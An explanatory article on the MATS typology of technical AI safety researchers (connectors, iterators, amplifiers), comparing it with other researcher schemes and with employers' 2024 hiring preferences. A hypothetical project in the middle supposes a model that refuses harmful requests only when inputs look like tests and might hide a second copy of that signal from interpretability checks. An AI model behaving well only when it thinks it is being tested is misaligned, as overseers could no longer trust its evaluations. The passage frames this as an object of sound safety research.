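# Connectors, iterators and amplifiers among technical AI safety researchers

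## What the three types are and where they came from

Connectors, iterators and amplifiers are three types of technical AI safety researcher. A connector links theoretical arguments to experiments and so opens new lines of research. An iterator advances an existing line of research through fast, well-chosen experiments. An amplifier has some technical understanding but contributes mainly by managing, coordinating and communicating, so that other researchers get more done. The names come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues wrote for MATS and published in May 2024. MATS is a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under established mentors.

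Technical AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave the way people want, and to find out when they don't. Interpretability research looks inside a neural network to work out what its parts compute. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that would hold even if a model worked against its operators. yams and colleagues define the field as the study of AI technology itself, present and future, rather than the policy or ethics around it. They include theory, but prefer it to be well grounded in experiment. They also warn that the jobs and grants of 2024 went mostly to prosaic alignment, which assumes developers will build powerful AI with methods much like today's. The three types therefore don't cover everyone who works on AI safety, and they largely leave out pure theorists with no interest in current systems.

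MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began as a pilot with five participants. One was Ryan Kidd, a physicist who went on to run the programme and co-write the 2024 report, as he told the podcast host Jacob Haimes in February 2026. MATS now describes itself as an educational research nonprofit. It pays fellows to do research for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and independent groups such as Redwood Research. MATS tells applicants that about 4–7% of them get in.

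The MATS research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024, which is too short to train a researcher from scratch. Because yams and colleagues thought the skills usually take years to build, they put more trust in finding applicants who were already 90% of the way there than in teaching even a very fast learner. The programme therefore mostly depends on selection, and to select well MATS has to know which kinds of people safety teams lack.

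MATS began the work to find out whether AI safety was short of research leaders above all, as people in the field often claimed. It concluded that this was somewhat true, mainly at mid-sized organisations. The team held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. By its own account, it spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. Kidd later recalled, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a more uniform group of lab leads and hiring managers, whose answers the team reduced to three archetypes.

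The authors took notes on conversations, many of them about hiring, and named the patterns they saw. They did not measure researchers' abilities and look for clusters. They knew of several earlier ways to divide researchers, but thought theirs was worth adding, especially because it suited the jobs and funding of the day.

### What each type does

Empirical researchers can think of more experiments than they have time to run, so they need a way to choose. Connectors, as yams and colleagues define them, use their own theoretical models and high-level ideas to work out which experiments would be informative. Other people choose on a hunch, or because everyone else is excited about a topic. Most connectors also know enough to design and run the experiments themselves.

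Connectors need a long time to absorb competing theories before they produce anything useful, and they are more prone than iterators to cling to their first understanding of the problem. Many build models of AI risk that no current experiment could correct. According to the people MATS interviewed, reading and lab work do not fully fix this. Connectors mature by arguing regularly with others who know the field.

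Iterators start from results. yams and colleagues call them strong empiricists who build tight feedback loops, and the habits they list form a cycle. Iterators predict how an experiment will come out, then run it quickly, and they plan ahead how to use any computing power that becomes free. They change their view a lot if the result contradicts the prediction and only a little if it doesn't, then use the new view to choose the next experiment. Experienced iterators often go straight from one experiment to the next without formally writing up what they found. They also learn from colleagues with little effort, for example when someone mentions over lunch that they tried the same thing last year and it failed.

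A good loop needs predictions as well as speed. Someone who runs forty experiments a week without predicting any of the results learns little from each, because no result can surprise them. Deciding which loops are worth running takes research taste, which MATS later defined as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

Amplifiers, in the 2024 definition, know enough to be useful as researchers but are strongest as communicators and as managers of people and projects. They seldom generate the research ideas. They may build up the field at large or serve as second-in-command to someone with stronger research taste. yams and colleagues call their effect multiplicative, which implies that it grows with the size of the team. If a team has *n* researchers who each produce one unit of work a month, another researcher of the same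 quality adds one unit, however large the team is. An amplifier who makes everybody more productive by a fraction *a* adds *a* × *n* units. If *a* is 0.2, the amplifier adds 0.4 units in a team of two and 2 units in a team of ten, and adds more than the extra researcher would once the team has more than five members. By the same reasoning, an amplifier adds nothing without a team and almost nothing to a worthless project.

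In a comment under the report, one of its authors roughly estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is in a sense responsible for about half of what the team produces, provided the organisation could not otherwise have hired them. Here the manager raises *n* rather than *a*. The estimate is a guess from experience, and the authors offer no measurement of either effect.

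### One project, three roles

In the same comment thread, an author argued that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more in interpretability than thirty iterators. A hypothetical project shows what these seven researchers might do each day.

A connector turns an argument into a research agenda, a set of linked questions and methods that can guide many projects. Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and every training example happens to look like a test. The rules "refuse" and "refuse when the input looks like a test" fit those examples equally well, so good behaviour in further tests can't show which one the model learned. Many people have worried about this in the abstract, but a connector works out how the model would differ internally in the two cases. If the refusals depend on an input looking like a test, the model must have some internal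 signal that separates test-like inputs from ordinary ones. Erasing that signal should then stop the refusals, whereas it should change nothing if the model simply refuses harmful requests. Researchers can test this by experiment, and then study how to find the signal, whether larger models have it, and whether more training removes it or only hides it.

An iterator takes on the job of finding the signal, and plans to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell test-like inputs from ordinary ones. The iterator predicts 90% accuracy. The probe scores 93% on new inputs in the same style, but only 58% when a colleague rewords them, where guessing would score 50%. It had mostly picked up on layout, because the tests were written as numbered lists and the ordinary requests were not. The iterator shelves the plan to move on to larger models, rewrites both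 sets of inputs in one layout, predicts 75% this time, and starts the run before going home. The iterator had to be suspicious of the 93% and check it with a quick test before building on it, but didn't need a theory of how AI might go wrong.

By the second month all five iterators are at work and the project has slowed down. Two of them have unknowingly built nearly the same set of inputs. Another is waiting for the connector to decide if a weak result should end a line of work. The amplifier reads code and results well enough to notice the duplication, which a manager with no technical background would probably miss, and merges the two sets. The amplifier also gets the connector to decide by Thursday and writes a two-page summary that the safety team at an AI company can use. If each iterator was losing one day in five to these problems, fixing them gives the project five more working days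 a week, the equivalent of a full-time researcher, without the amplifier running any experiments.

In real projects, a researcher of one type may do the work of another. The iterator with the failed probe, for example, may take on a connector's work by asking why layout matters so much, then developing a new account of how models tell situations apart and three experiments to test it.

### How loosely the authors meant it

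yams and colleagues expected this kind of drift. They offered the types as a handle on a complicated set of skills, and as something less strict than the character classes in a computer game. Abilities tend to converge with experience, they wrote, so that neat sorting of senior people often isn't possible. A footnote adds that few people fit one type purely, and the authors apply this even to the well-known researchers they name as examples, such as Paul Christiano for connectors and Ethan Perez for iterators. They left out many influential people who did not obviously fit anywhere.

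Despite this caveat, they announced that they would use the three words as though they were professions, like "software developer", and the rest of their report describes organisations hiring iterators in that way. Readers can easily forget the caveat as a result. An organisation can want "an iterator", but they say that nearly all applicants are mixtures of the types.

The authors divide only iterators into experienced and inexperienced. They didn't divide connectors because connectors take so long to produce anything of value that the distinction hardly seemed worth making. Experience still matters for connectors. Elsewhere in the same report, the authors say that inexperienced connectors tend to contribute little, while experienced ones can change the direction of the whole field. An inexperienced iterator, though, can already help a team with a long list of experiments to run. The authors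 give no explicit reason for not dividing amplifiers, but they do say that amplifiers mature on the job, as in any profession, and that organisations often hire them successfully from other fields. An amplifier who is new to AI safety may therefore have fifteen years of management experience. The division seems to follow the job market, since iterators are the one type in which a beginner and a veteran could both find work as AI safety researchers, doing noticeably different things.

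### How the definitions moved

The description of the iterator changed most. In the 2024 report, beginners may be content to work on a problem simply because they have heard it is useful, and they can develop taste later by running many experiments and talking to people. One of the authors also wrote in the comments that research engineer, a job that largely involves building tools and infrastructure, was a fairly typical role for an iterator.

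Kidd has since defined iterators differently. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution described them as essentially machine learning engineers, Kidd corrected this to scientists and engineers. A month later, Haimes passed on a friend's complaint that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd replied that an iterator is someone with strong research taste who works within a paradigm, not an engineer who just carries out tasks. The example was Kidd's own doctorate in quantum physics, which involved new hypotheses and new tests within established theories, with no ambition to replace those theories.

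By that standard, the beginner of 2024 is not yet an iterator. Haimes had met one or two MATS alumni with very good technical skills who could not test a hypothesis and analyse the results with the rigour the work needed. Kidd granted that selection sometimes goes wrong, and said that there is no solid method for teaching taste and that forming and testing more hypotheses helps most. The stricter definition describes a good researcher better, but it is less useful for sorting applicants, because most have not had the chance to show any taste. MATS now tries to look for taste early, and for the cohort that starts in January 2027 it gave applicants to its empirical track one or two standard assessments that cover research taste as well as technical implementation. Yet MATS's follow-up study, based on 23 interviews in late 2025, again describes iterators as people who quickly execute experiments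 and ideas on established agendas, and treats taste as a separate skill that is in short supply.

The uncertainty about amplifiers was there from the start. The 2024 definition requires enough technical ability to be useful as a researcher, but further on the same authors say that amplifiers usually hold non-technical jobs and often have "non-zero technical experience", which is a much lower requirement. Kidd later described amplifiers to Haimes as "plural", "liminal" and "relational". They are plural because they do many jobs, from management to communications to strategy. They are liminal, or in between, because they are more technical than most operations or personnel staff and can follow a research paper, but do less technical work than researchers. They are relational because their work helps other people do better rather than producing a paper.

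Kidd thought the closest job title to amplifier is technical program manager, someone who coordinates technical projects and understands the work without doing most of it. Kidd was firm that the amplifier role is not operations. Plenty of operations staff read machine learning papers for fun, but they typically lack a research or engineering background. However, Kidd also counted people without a technical degree as great amplifiers if they had picked up enough context or had a technical co-founder.

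In the same conversation, Kidd said that the field had no good way of training amplifiers. Later in 2026, MATS opened a track for founders, field-builders and generalists, arguing that good ideas outnumber the people able to carry them out, whom it calls "general managers". This group overlaps largely but not completely with amplifiers, because a founder starts something new and a lieutenant, by definition, does not.

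The term "connector" lost part of its meaning as it was restated. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the team chose the word because these researchers bridge the gap between theoretical arguments about AI safety and the empirical techniques that might make AI safe. This bridging produces new lines of experiment. The host restated this as people who define research agendas where none existed, leaving out the theory. The follow-up study from MATS similarly describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, and the same passage uses the term "agenda-setters". Kidd gave Haimes another version, in which the typical connector carries ideas from one discipline into another, for example from evolutionary biology or game theory into AI safety.

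These descriptions overlap, but they don't always fit the same people. Someone who stumbles on an odd experimental result and builds a team around it, without ever working on theory, has set an agenda but is not a connector in the 2024 sense. A researcher can also be a connector without setting an agenda, for example by using a theoretical argument to design an experiment that settles a question in someone else's programme.

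## Other ways of dividing researchers: theorist and builder, lead and contributor

Both people are hard to place because the MATS types combine two questions: whether a researcher starts from theory or from experiments, and whether they open new agendas or work within existing ones.

Most of the older schemes sort researchers by a single question, or treat the two questions separately. MATS named several of them in 2024: Charlie Rogers-Smith and Rohin Shah's research leads and contributors; John Wentworth's theorists, experimentalists and distillators; Adam Shimi's mosaics and palimpsests; and Vanessa Kosoy's prosers and poets. The MATS team didn't explain these terms or compare them with its own. Comparing the schemes is useful because a person who fits nowhere in one can have an ordinary job title in another.

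### Theorists, experimentalists and explainers

Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentored at MATS in the summer of 2022, put participants in teams of three and gave each member a role. Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) calls the roles theorist, experimentalist and "distillitator", a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator" that MATS later spelled "distillator". The distillitator helps the other two express their ideas clearly and writes up the team's work for people outside it.

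Pairing a theorist with an experimentalist makes sense because research is a search through a huge number of possible theories. Suppose exactly one of a million candidates is right. Twenty yes-or-no questions would find it if each one halved the remaining candidates, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. Testing the candidates one at a time would take about half a million tests on average, because almost every test would rule out only one theory. Theory is needed to find the questions that rule out many candidates at once, and experiments answer them. Wentworth's example is the transistor, as told by the writer Jason Crawford. Its inventors noticed something strange in semiconductors, came up with a theory to explain it, built a device based on the theory, found that it didn't work as expected, and went back to theorising.

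This leads Wentworth to a different idea of a good experiment from the one MATS associates with iterators. An iterator predicts a result and then checks it. Wentworth objects that testing one hypothesis yields at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and wants experiments that give a useful view of the whole system. For example, a researcher might compute the largest singular values of a matrix in a neural network, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is much larger than the others, nearly all the information is passing along a single direction. The researcher may also notice something in the numbers that they had no hypothesis about. An iterator could still predict the singular values first, and in practice that may be the best way to notice a surprise.

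Wentworth bases the facilitator's half of the third role on a claim by Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. Soares holds that turning a vague intuition into a proof takes at most two people, and that the second should only help the first to explain. The facilitator asks for examples and restates the argument, but doesn't suggest solutions or point out flaws, because a half-formed idea is easily lost when somebody offers a different one. People find this difficult, and Wentworth reports that almost nobody interrupts enough to ask for concrete examples, which he wants facilitators to do constantly, even if it is annoying.

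The MATS type nearest to the distillitator is the amplifier, and Wentworth too describes the facilitator as multiplying somebody else's thoughts. But distillitators do this by talking and writing, and they need not manage anyone. Someone who spends a month turning a colleague's notes into a paper that other researchers can follow could pass as an amplifier, because the MATS definition includes communicators. They would still be a poor candidate for most of the jobs MATS had in mind, which involve running projects and looking after staff.

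Wentworth treats the three roles as duties and encourages people to do one another's work. The experimentalist, for instance, has to make sure that somebody writes the code, but doesn't have to write it. The division still rests on the belief that very few people are strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing. MATS's connectors are supposed to be strong in theory and experiment. If Wentworth is right, connectors will always be scarce, but a team that can't find one may be able to get much of the same work from a theorist and an experimentalist who talk every day.

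Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a beginner should aim to be a purely conceptual theorist. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it ends in code or a proof, and that they will have to write the code or proof themselves. Ngo makes an exception for threat modelling (working out how AI could lead to catastrophe), but considers most of that too vague as well. Senior researchers may be able to think at a high level after years of working directly with models.

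That advice is aimed at people who hope to supply ideas and leave the rest to others, not at those who do mathematics. Ngo recommends several lines of formal theory, including Kosoy's, but warns that success there is even more unevenly spread than in the rest of alignment research. Ngo also wants researchers to look hard for the basic intuition behind a research direction, to guide their own experiments or proofs. This kind of thinking is close to what connectors do.

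### Three meanings of "builder"

People in the field often contrast theorists with builders. The distinction has no single source, and "builder" has at least three meanings, one of which describes a kind of theorist.

In everyday use, a builder makes systems, while a theorist produces arguments. A builder might write software that splits a neural network across several processors when it is too large for one, or reorganize a tangled codebase so that colleagues can run experiments faster.

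The mathematician Timothy Gowers used "builder" in a different sense when he divided mathematicians into problem-solvers, whose main aim is to settle particular questions, and theory-builders, who care more about developing and understanding general theories. Shimi applied the division to alignment and argued that the field needed theory-builders more, because its researchers didn't yet agree on what the fundamental questions were. A theory-builder or a problem-solver may never make anything that runs on a computer. Andrew Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem somebody else had stated, entirely with theory. The proof took him years, so problem-solvers don't have to be iterators, who rely on getting results quickly.

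The last meaning of "builder" comes from an exercise that alignment researchers call builder–breaker. The builder proposes a way to make an AI system safe, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. These roles are temporary, and the same person can take both at different times. In the earlier hypothetical project, for example, researchers erase a model's internal signal for test-like inputs to see whether it stops refusing harmful requests. If it keeps refusing, they conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend on being tested. A breaker could reply that the model may hold a second copy of the signal, so that the refusals survive the erasure and the researchers trust a model they shouldn't. The builder might then suggest searching for copies, and the breaker would look for a flaw in that plan.

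Wentworth used a similar exercise, called the "game tree of alignment", at MATS. A group lists strategies, ways each could fail, patches for those failures, and ways the patches could fail. The tree soon becomes unmanageable, so the group then looks for obstacles that appear on many branches. Participants practise the thinking expected of a theorist, though the strategies are about how to build safe systems.

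"Builder" in a job advert almost certainly means the first kind, but in an essay calling for more builders in alignment it could mean either of the first two. A reader who guesses wrong will understand the opposite of what the writer meant.

Shimi has also proposed a division between mosaics and palimpsests, which is meant to sort bodies of work rather than people. In a mosaic, every piece fits a structure laid down in advance. A palimpsest, named after manuscripts that scribes scraped and wrote over, grows by repeated revision of a vague first idea. The division has little to do with whether the work is theoretical. An iterator who runs a hundred experiments may be filling in a mosaic that a connector designed, and a theorist who rewrites one argument for ten years may be producing a palimpsest. It is also hard to tell from outside which kind a body of work is. One researcher whose work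 Shimi had listed as a mosaic objected that it had involved constant rewriting, and Shimi changed the label.

### Leads and contributors

Shah divides researchers by responsibility into research leads and contributors. Rogers-Smith copied this division almost entirely from Shah's career advice into *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide for newcomers. Research leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Either can do theoretical or empirical work, which gives four roles.

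The four roles require different mixtures of skill. An empirical lead needs strong research taste and a strong knowledge of both alignment and machine learning, but only moderate programming ability. An empirical contributor needs strong programming ability and moderate research taste. Theoretical leads need the best judgement of all because they get so little correction from reality. Some do mathematical work, which usually ends in a theorem or a new framework. Others do conceptual work and use mathematics mainly to tell whether they have solved the problem. In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer of theoretical contributors, the Alignment Research Center. The MATS classification covers theoretical leads and contributors only if they also apply theory to experiments.

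Rogers-Smith and Shah acknowledge that choosing and executing overlap. Leads have to be able to execute, and contributors constantly have to decide what to do next. Shah divided the roles this way largely because leads tended to have doctorates, which seem to teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. But Rogers-Smith could name ten people without a PhD who were working as leads and clearly deserved funding.

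Some companies' job titles reflected the same division. In 2022 DeepMind hired research scientists, who needed a PhD, and research engineers, who didn't. Both could lead a project if they convinced a manager and some collaborators that it was worthwhile, but the company expected only scientists to do so. Anthropic called everyone a "member of technical staff". According to Rogers-Smith, the boundary between research and engineering was already disappearing at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because those companies cared less about doctorates and partly because their research depended more on large-scale engineering than on novel directions.

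Leads can be iterators as well as connectors. An inexperienced iterator is a contributor, but an iterator by Kidd's stricter definition may well run a team, which makes that person a lead who works within an established agenda. MATS classes Chris Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research, as an iterator and Paul Christiano as a connector, while Rogers-Smith gives both as examples of research leads who set good, novel agendas. The classifications differ because Rogers-Smith was looking at what the two had started, while MATS was looking at how they work.

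A connector may also not be a lead. A junior engineer at a company may have a theoretical insight that suggests an excellent experiment but have no authority to assign anyone to it. Leadership depends partly on position, so a change of employer can make someone a lead, or stop them being one, without changing their abilities.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offers career-changers a list of aptitudes as a different starting point. Rogers-Smith recommends that people go through it, ask which aptitudes they could become great at, and only then ask how to use them on the problems they care about. The list therefore sorts people by what they might excel at, and a person can match several entries. Ngo gives similar advice, and thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs most differences in importance between AI safety jobs. A friend of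 Ngo's had held four jobs at four leading alignment organisations, and a scheme based on existing job titles would have left out all four, because none existed until she suggested that the organisations hire someone with her skills.

### The missing managers

All these schemes handle management badly. Rogers-Smith sets aside field-building and "meta" work before listing any roles. Gowers and Shimi were dividing intellectual work, so they don't mention managers. Wentworth leaves managers out because he deliberately kept the teams small enough not to need them.

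Wentworth's rule is that at most three people can actively work on the same thing in the same place. A fourth rarely helps, and with five the team starts to split into subgroups. Beyond three, somebody has to break the work into separate pieces. The number of pairs who may need to keep each other informed also grows faster than the number of people. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Wentworth's three-person teams have three, while the seven-person project described earlier has 21. The distillitator can ask good questions to keep three people's understanding of the work consistent, but can't keep 21 pairs informed about each other's unfinished experiments.

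*AI safety technical research*, a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the same division into leads and contributors, but its leads manage a team as well as proposing projects and setting direction. 80,000 Hours also warns that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. If leads are the managers, that shortage is hard to fix, since most leads have doctorates and take years to train. An organisation could instead have different people manage the team and direct the research. In the comments on the 2024 report, a MATS author pointed out that DeepMind already did this, with people managers alongside research leads, so it could require less of the managers it hired.

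The main advantage of the MATS scheme over the alternatives is that it gives managers their own category. A contributor who is a mediocre programmer but unusually good at keeping eight people working well together looks like a weak candidate under Shah's division and a promising amplifier under MATS's.

### Engineers, program managers and operations staff

The MATS scheme handles engineers less well. In ranking the needs of small organisations, the MATS report listed machine learning engineers separately from iterators, in effect adding a fourth category that it never defined. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team complained in the comments that the report had underrated research engineers. The team had recently published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a large study of the features inside one of Anthropic's models, which the commenter said would have been completely impossible without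 engineers who solved serious infrastructure problems.

In reply, a MATS author called the job a typical one for iterators, which fits badly with Kidd's stricter definition. Someone who spends a year making it possible to store and process billions of numbers from inside a model may not test any hypothesis about AI safety in that time. Shah's list has a separate entry for software engineers, who don't necessarily need to know any machine learning. One person at Anthropic told Rogers-Smith's readers that years of writing code were the hard part and that the company could teach the rest.

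Operations staff are deliberately excluded from the typology. Kidd complained to Haimes that effective altruists, members of the charitable movement from which much of AI safety grew, had for about five years called everything other than research "operations". It is easy to use the word this broadly because operations staff do whatever an organisation needs to operate, which varies between organisations.

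Haimes suggested that AI safety was short of amplifiers because technically trained people looked down on operations jobs and didn't apply for them. Kidd replied that MATS had no trouble attracting operations applicants, and had recently hired only 2–3% of them. Kidd said the shortage was of technical program managers, and argued that somebody who can't code will struggle to coordinate software engineers, even if the job involves hardly any coding. An operations manager can deal with an unpaid cloud-computing bill that has stopped a project, but if the project has stopped because two groups have been using different versions of the same data, somebody has to read enough code to find that out.

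MATS hires people from different backgrounds for research management and operations. Its research managers, who support participants and their projects, have mostly worked in academic research or data science, though a few were product managers. Its operations staff have mostly run operations at effective companies, and some have founded companies. Kidd believes people can move in either direction, but that moving from research to operations is easier because researchers can learn operations skills from colleagues at a well-run organisation, whereas technical skills are harder to learn on the job. Kidd also says that many amplifiers are sociable researchers who burned out on research.

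The distinction also affects pay and status. MATS pays market rates, which are lower for operations than for technical work. Both Haimes and Kidd had heard of people in AI safety whose listeners looked disappointed when they said they worked in operations. A capable coordinator therefore has good reason to prefer the title of program manager, whatever the work involves. Even Kidd doesn't always keep to the distinction, and in the same conversation described amplifiers as the kind of people that growing organisations need for management and "people operations", which most companies call human resources.

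### Founders

The 2024 report contains little about founders, and a MATS author explained in the comments that the team had deliberately avoided the question of who should start new organisations. Kidd addressed it in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay written with ChatGPT's help. Kidd argued that AI safety gives too much credit to researchers and prolific writers and too little to founders and field-builders (people who recruit, train or house researchers), so talented organisers either leave or become researchers. Kidd acknowledged having less evidence than the claims deserved, and an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder.

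Applications to MATS from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and those from participants even faster, while the number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 1.25 a year, it would become about six times larger. Growing tenfold would require a factor of 1.33 a year, and growing a hundredfold would require 1.78. Kidd concluded that the field needs more organisations that can absorb and train people, and therefore more people to found them.

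Kidd also suggested reasons why founders are scarce. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, which doesn't help them win over investors or release a first product. The movements behind AI safety grew up around academics and individual technologists, and they admire the lone thinker with an original idea, whereas in the technology industry founders have more prestige than almost anyone. Grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. To address the shortage, Kidd asked podcasts to interview more founders, career advisers to treat founding as a proper career path, and funders to ask explicitly for new organisations.

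Kidd anticipated some objections. One was that the field lacks good ideas rather than organisers. Kidd listed agendas that could take on more people, and added that if ideas are the bottleneck, somebody should start programmes to find them. Another was that fast growth would lower standards. Kidd replied that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high. A third was that great founders succeed without help. Kidd pointed out that the startup incubator Y Combinator has helped produce some very good companies, and that MATS itself might have struggled to grow if Kidd hadn't met the right people at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

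The longest critical comment under the essay disputed the claim about standards. The critic argued that programmes offering money and prestige attract people who learn to look like good candidates, and that tests of quality become less reliable as the number of such people grows. The critic thought that MATS participants had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd answered that the programme's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025, but the critic rightly replied that the rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd's better evidence was that mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had all risen. The critic suspected that newer mentors simply wanted machine learning skill and were getting it. Kidd granted that a smaller share of participants now had a strong connector's disposition, though probably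 a larger number did, since the cohorts had grown. The critic may have been looking for strategic understanding of AI risk, and Kidd mostly for the ability to do research.

The critic also thought the best organisations were founded by people who wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem as they went. An ordinary business soon finds out if nobody wants its product, but a safety organisation can get paid for years without making anyone safer, so its founder has to be able to judge whether its work helps. Without that ability, the critic predicted, many new founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two startups from the AI safety community that had done so, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Kidd agreed that founders should develop their ideas in discussion, and that those who start research organisations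 should often lead papers, but did not agree that every founder has to publish original research.

Another commenter criticised the idea of multiplication itself, arguing that it is hard to get other people to work on the right problem and that they easily drift towards a more tractable one that doesn't matter. The commenter accused MATS of having done this by replacing mentors who worked on the real problems. Whether or not that is fair to MATS, the point holds for every amplifier. If a new programme trains a hundred researchers and only ten of them work on anything useful, its founder has added ten useful researchers and ninety who are paid for work that isn't useful.

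These arguments are partly about different people. According to the 2024 interviews, most small research organisations form around the vision of a single connector who founded them. The demand that founders have good research ideas of their own makes most sense for these connectors. Kidd's list of successful founders includes them, but also the founders of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Constellation, which runs a shared office for AI safety workers. This second group chooses who gets taught and who gets a desk, and can take advice on which research is promising. They resemble amplifiers, though they answer to no research lead. The critics' worry still applies to them in that they need enough judgement to pick their advisers.

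"Founder" is therefore better thought of as something a person does than as a fourth type. A connector can found a laboratory, an amplifier a training programme, and an infrastructure engineer a company that sells monitoring software. They share a willingness to take risks and raise money, which none of the schemes covers.

### Four people under four schemes

Four invented people show where the schemes differ. Noor is an independent mathematician who has spent two years trying to prove somebody else's conjecture about when an AI agent would let its operators switch it off. Tomasz, who has no interest in theory, found a strange experimental result by chance and now runs a team of three that investigates it. Ifeoma builds the software that lets researchers at an AI company run experiments on its largest models. Greg used to be a data scientist and now manages eight researchers, but other people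 choose their research questions.

The schemes agree on little beyond Noor being a theorist and Tomasz working with experiments. Both are leads in Shah's sense because each decided what to work on, but Noor hardly fits the MATS types. Tomasz is an iterator by the 2024 definition, but if his result grows into a new agenda, he would be a connector under MATS's follow-up study, which equates connectors with agenda-setters. Ifeoma builds more than anyone else here but is not a builder in Gowers's sense. Greg has a clear place only in the MATS scheme.

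| Person | MATS: how do they contribute? | Wentworth: what is their duty in a small team? | Rogers-Smith and Shah: do they choose projects or carry them out? | Gowers: do they solve problems or build theories? | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, who is trying to prove a conjecture | No clear type; a connector if the proof leads to experiments | Theorist | Theoretical research lead | Problem-solver | A lead in one scheme, missing from another |
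| Tomasz, who leads a team studying an odd result | Iterator in 2024; arguably a connector in the follow-up study | Experimentalist | Empirical research lead | Problem-solver | Whether a new agenda has to start from theory |
| Ifeoma, who builds research software | Iterator in 2024; no clear type by Kidd's stricter definition | Experimentalist, if she also codes the experiments | Software engineer | Neither | Whether making research possible counts as doing it |
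| Greg, who manages eight researchers | Amplifier | No clear role; a distillitator when he helps colleagues explain their ideas | No clear role | Neither | Whether management is a separate contribution |

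## What employers said in interviews

In 2024, organisations with 10 to 30 staff told MATS that they most wanted amplifiers, who manage researchers but leave the research questions to others. Other employers mostly wanted iterators first, and hardly any had a vacancy for a connector. These answers come from the 31 interviews that produced the typology. When MATS interviewed employers again in late 2025, they said much the same about the three types, but their main complaint was now a shortage of senior people who could supervise beginners.

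### How MATS combined 31 interviews

yams and colleagues didn't publish any of the anonymous interviews on its own. They merged the conversations into a "distilled consensus", keeping what they thought was both valuable and responsible to share. Anonymity probably made people franker, for instance about which well-known researchers they wouldn't hire. But the authors gave no counts, so nobody outside MATS can tell whether 12 or 28 of the 31 wanted iterators most.

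Some findings may rest on very few interviews. The authors discuss frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), small organisations, growing organisations, independent researchers and universities. They left out governance organisations because they doubted they had enough data. If the interviews had been split evenly among all six groups, including governance, each would have had about five, and one person changing their mind could have reversed a close ranking.

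The meaning of the answers also depends on whether the interviewees were the varied group listed in the paper or the lab leads and hiring managers Kidd remembered. A hiring manager can describe a post that has stayed empty for six months, whereas a strategist can only give an opinion about what the field lacks. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had sought the most senior safety person at every hiring AI safety organisation it could find. If so, it would have missed organisations that wanted staff but couldn't afford to advertise.

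MATS published the report in May 2024 as *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* and later changed the title to refer to the needs of safety teams. The new title is more accurate because employers may want different people than the field needs.

### What each kind of employer wanted

yams and colleagues measured the size of organisations in FTE, or full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one. They had no category for independent organisations with more than 30 FTE.

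| Employer | First choice | Second choice | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a frontier AI company | Iterators, preferably experienced | Amplifiers | Little interest in connectors |
| Organisation with fewer than 10 FTE | Iterators with some experience | Machine learning engineers | Little need for amplifiers, very little for connectors |
| Organisation with 10–30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators | Little interest in connectors |
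| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors | No mention of amplifiers |
| Universities | Iterators | No ranking | More interest in connectors than at companies or small organisations |

Safety teams at frontier AI companies had more experiments than they could run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced iterators who could plan and carry out a series of experiments without stopping to formalise each result. Almost every job at these companies also required excellent software development skills. yams and colleagues warned that many developers would be overwhelmed by a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They added that good code stays useful, because nearly everything such a company does relies on software it wrote itself.

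Small organisations already had a connector, usually the founder, and needed people to test the founder's ideas. They could do without amplifiers because they were short of money and the founders usually had enough social and organisational skill between them. This fits the arithmetic, since someone who makes everyone on a team of four 20% more productive adds less than one full-time researcher's work.

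Organisations began to need amplifiers as they approached about 20 full-time-equivalent staff. There is much more to coordinate at that size, since 10 people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190. These organisations wanted help managing people, projects and research. They didn't require an iterator's speed or a connector's vision, though they would have welcomed either.

Several growing organisations had hoped to find an amplifier who also had strong research taste. They told MATS that people with taste and vision seemed to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. Because their leaders could provide the research taste, the organisations looked for people who worked well with others and knew something about AI safety. They avoided people with strong opinions about strategy who might resist the existing leadership.

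The pattern may be real, but employers could also see it if taste and willingness to compromise were unrelated. Suppose an organisation interviews only people who are outstanding in at least one of the two. Any interviewee without taste will then be very willing to compromise, so the two qualities will look like opposites.

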